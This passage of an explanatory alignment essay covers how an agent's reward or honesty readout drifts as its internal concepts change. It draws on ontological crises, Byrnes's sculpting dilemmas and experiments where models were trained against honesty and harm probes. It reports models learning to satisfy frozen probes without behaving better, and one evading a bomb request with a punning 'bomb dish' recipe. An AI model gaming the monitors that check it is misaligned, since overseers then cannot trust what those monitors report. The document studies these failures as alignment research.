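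To test the reward head, Nijjer took its average prediction at moments of real success and subtracted its average prediction at moments without reward. On the task that the agent always forgot, this difference ended at 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size in three runs. The agent's scores on that task fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. The agent could still recognise success but had mostly lost the ability to achieve it. Nijjer restored the skill by having the agent imagine attempts at the task, grade them with the frozen reward and value heads, and imitate the best quarter.

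Freezing either the actor or the world model worked badly in Nijjer's test with two tasks. When Nijjer froze the actor after it had learned the first task, its scores on that task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 because the world model's code changed. Freezing the world model stopped the agent from learning the second task at all, though Nijjer tried this only once.

A reward readout can therefore keep working as the world model learns, if the two keep training together. But Nijjer's agent was small, and its record contained the correct reward for every moment, so the reward head had no errors to learn. A record of which statements people had believed to be honest would contain many errors that the reward head could learn.

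Designers could try to stop the drift by holding the old pattern still. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks while replaying examples from earlier ones. The networks remembered the first task even though its patterns drifted. When Si and Qin penalised movement of those patterns, the drift shrank and accuracy on the first task held up, but the networks became worse at learning new tasks. An agent whose honesty pattern was held still might also become worse at learning new tasks, although a different kind of penalty might impair learning less.

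### When the concept itself changes

Realigning a readout helps only if the agent still has the concept. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Suppose the agent knows only classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

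His solution is to translate the goal. Let U₀ be the value the agent gives to each state of its old model, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state t of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation ψ in the opposite direction, and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. The procedure translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with the new model's own prediction. It runs the same test in reverse, and also checks that corresponding states lead the agent to expect the same observations. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

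Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here Tᵃ is a table of the effects of action a, A is a table of what the agent observes in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search was as follows:

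| New position | Corresponding old position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same translation would give position 4 in the new model a value of 1 and position 3 a value of about 0.5. The agent would then aim for position 4, one step from the right-hand end, when the programmer might have meant position 3, two steps from the left-hand end. Those were the same place in the old model, so the old goal doesn't determine which one the programmer meant.

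De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also starts from a model that the programmer understood well enough to assign values to. An agent that learns from scratch has no such model until somebody finds and labels its concepts.

Even a perfect translation can carry a mistake forward. Suppose the programmers give a value of 1 to the agent's June concept of honesty, which covers any statement that turns out to be true, and by September the agent has separated truth from sincerity. If the translation goes by truth, as the June concept did, the values come out like this:

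| September concept | June concept | Translated value | Value the programmers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and true | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Sincere but mistaken | Dishonest | 0 | 1 |
| Meant as a lie but true by luck | Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Meant as a lie and false | Dishonest | 0 | 0 |

The translation is faithful to the June concept, so the agent now values lucky lies but not honest mistakes. Correcting this requires new information about what the programmers wanted.

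### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

New labels could supply that information, but an agent that keeps learning from labels also learns their errors. Byrnes explores this conflict in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The longer a brain-like agent's desires keep adjusting to the reward function, the more closely they fit it, including its loopholes, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. In under-sculpting, desires stop updating or update more slowly while beliefs keep changing.

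The simplest way to avoid over-sculpting would be to stop all updates to desires at a chosen moment, but Byrnes considers this too crude. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early can help because a network tends to learn the simple, correct pattern before it learns the noise. He doubts that the right pattern would come first here, since he expects an agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He is more hopeful about stopping some updates and allowing others.

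The main danger of stopping is what Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and a new situation may fit only some of them. Suppose an agent values helpfulness and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person would consider the case from several angles and consult their moral feelings, but an agent with a frozen value has nothing comparable to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value, and so become indifferent.

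Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because of a kind of illusion. When we ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, we are largely asking whether it seems good to us. Our concept therefore appears to extend sensibly to any situation, but we are mostly judging each situation by our own reactions to it.

One reader of the essay was less worried, because language models such as Claude can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. The reader also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history people with the same instincts as ours lived beside slaves without objecting. Byrnes had already responded to the first point in a footnote, where he says that language models have read a lot of science fiction, so cases that look unfamiliar may not be. He says a real test would be as foreign to them as today's world would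 be to an ancient Egyptian.

### Two dilemmas

In July 2026, Byrnes restated the problem as two dilemmas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He calls the first the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Visceral reactions are the quick feelings of good or bad that short-term predictors produce. Suppose some system labels events as honest or dishonest, and the labels train these reactions. If the training never stops, new technology or new situations will eventually make the labels differ from what the designers meant, and the agent will follow the labels. If the training stops, the agent's concepts will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did.

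The value drift dilemma is about the agent's values as a whole. If designers don't lock in any values, they can't predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they lock some in, such as that torture is bad, they rule out moral progress and may also build a brittle agent, because the locked-in values depend on concepts the agent may outgrow.

Byrnes finds all these options intuitively unacceptable. He describes rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other side. He concludes that this can't be a good reason to think alignment is impossible, since humanity would face both dilemmas even without AGI. If he has to choose, he tentatively prefers to let reactions keep updating and leave values unlocked, as they are in people, and to rely on the agent's own foresight to protect the values it cares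 about.

But an agent with foresight would protect bad values as carefully as good ones. Byrnes also hopes to postpone some of the trouble by having an early agent work on the problem before anyone deploys radical new technology, though he accepts that an agent could transform its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

### Updating the weights but not the labels

One option between freezing everything and learning from every new label is to store a set of carefully labelled examples, show them to the agent again as it learns, and refit the readout to the activity they now produce. The readout's weights would then follow changes in the agent's internal code without new labels.

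*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a version of this on language models. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect dishonesty or harmfulness in a model's activity, then trained the model to produce activity that the probes classed as good. When the probes were frozen, the model soon learned to satisfy them without behaving better. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the same labelled examples, the model's behaviour improved. A model trained this way for honesty was less likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, it objected that the claim was false, whereas the original model had written the article.

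A model can still satisfy refitted probes in unexpected ways. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the model trained against harmfulness gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless, but the model hadn't learned to refuse.

This experiment is a harder test than ordinary drift because training pushed the model towards whatever would satisfy the probes. *Controllable AI* (2026) treats going stale and being exploited as separate ways for a learned reward to fail. It adds that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from a trusted earlier model, limits the drift but doesn't repair the reward.

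Designers can also freeze the readout together with a copy of the network it reads from. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), part of the reward depended on a network's internal representation of each answer. This part hardly changed over 1,000 training steps when the representation came from a frozen copy (variance 0.002), but it varied more when the representation came from the model in training (variance 0.087). In the second case, the finished model also won fewer of its comparisons with a standard competitor, 87.1% instead of 90.8%. Freezing the copy keeps the representation from changing, but it also stops the copy's concepts from developing, so the copy would still fail to distinguish honesty from truth after the agent had learned the difference.

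| Method | If the code moves | If the concept splits | If labels contain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the readout | It loses the signal | It keeps the old meaning at best | It learns no new errors |
| Keep learning from new labels | It can follow | It can follow if the labels mark the difference | It learns the new errors |
| Refit to stored examples | It can follow | It can follow if the examples cover the difference | It keeps the old errors but adds none |
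| Freeze the readout and a copy of the model | It is unaffected | It keeps the old meaning | It learns no new errors |

Refitting to stored examples looks like the best compromise when a concept moves, but when a concept splits, it depends on the programmers having anticipated the split. In June, they would have needed to include correctly labeled honest mistakes and lucky lies among their examples, when the agent could not yet tell them apart from other statements.

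### How animals and people cope

Imprinting comes close to freezing the predictor, because in Byrnes's sketch the predictor that recognises a gosling's mother stops learning after the critical period. If the gosling's visual code then drifted as fast as the odour code in mice, a completely frozen predictor would lose half its signal within about two months. These experiments didn't measure drift in a young bird's imprinting memory, but real birds have some protection. They see their mother every day, and daily exposure slowed the drift in mice. Their attachments also keep adjusting to some extent, since chicks can transfer to a new object and later return to the first. A gosling's target is also easier to keep in place because nothing the gosling learns later will split its mother into two concepts.

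Adults seem to keep some reactions fixed and update others. A person with a strong fear of spiders can encounter thousands of harmless ones and still keep that fear, because the brainstem defers to the predictor's alarm. Byrnes connects this with what Scott Alexander calls trapped priors, beliefs so strong that contrary experience doesn't change them.

Social feelings may rely on a more selective pause in learning. Byrnes imagines Omega, a supernatural being, offering to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know and the aliens have no faces or voices that his innate detectors could recognise. In 2025 he attributed this partly to a gate, like the one for unseen spiders, that keeps a predictor from learning to ignore the suffering of anyone who is absent.

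By July 2026 he thought he had given the pause too much credit. He now says that pausing updates by itself tends to produce phobias and excessive caution rather than kindness. He refuses because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy, which is the right thing for it to depend on. A designer therefore can't make up for a badly chosen target by pausing updates at the right time.

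People also manage their own future desires. They refuse addictive drugs, for example, and someone on a long campaign against nuclear weapons would turn down a meditation workshop that promised to make him content with the world as it is. Yet people often welcome gradual changes in what they want and describe themselves as older and wiser, though a cynic could say that they have no choice and are making the best of it. Human values do drift, and people mostly judge the results by the values they have ended up with.

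People may rarely go through conceptual changes as severe as those an AGI could. Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that even losing one's faith in God is at most a mild ontological crisis. The former believer no longer believes in gods but still believes in selves, other people and ordinary matter. An agent that came to describe everything in terms of microscopic particles, or of things even less familiar, would have to work out what honesty meant when its description no longer included speakers or beliefs as separate things.
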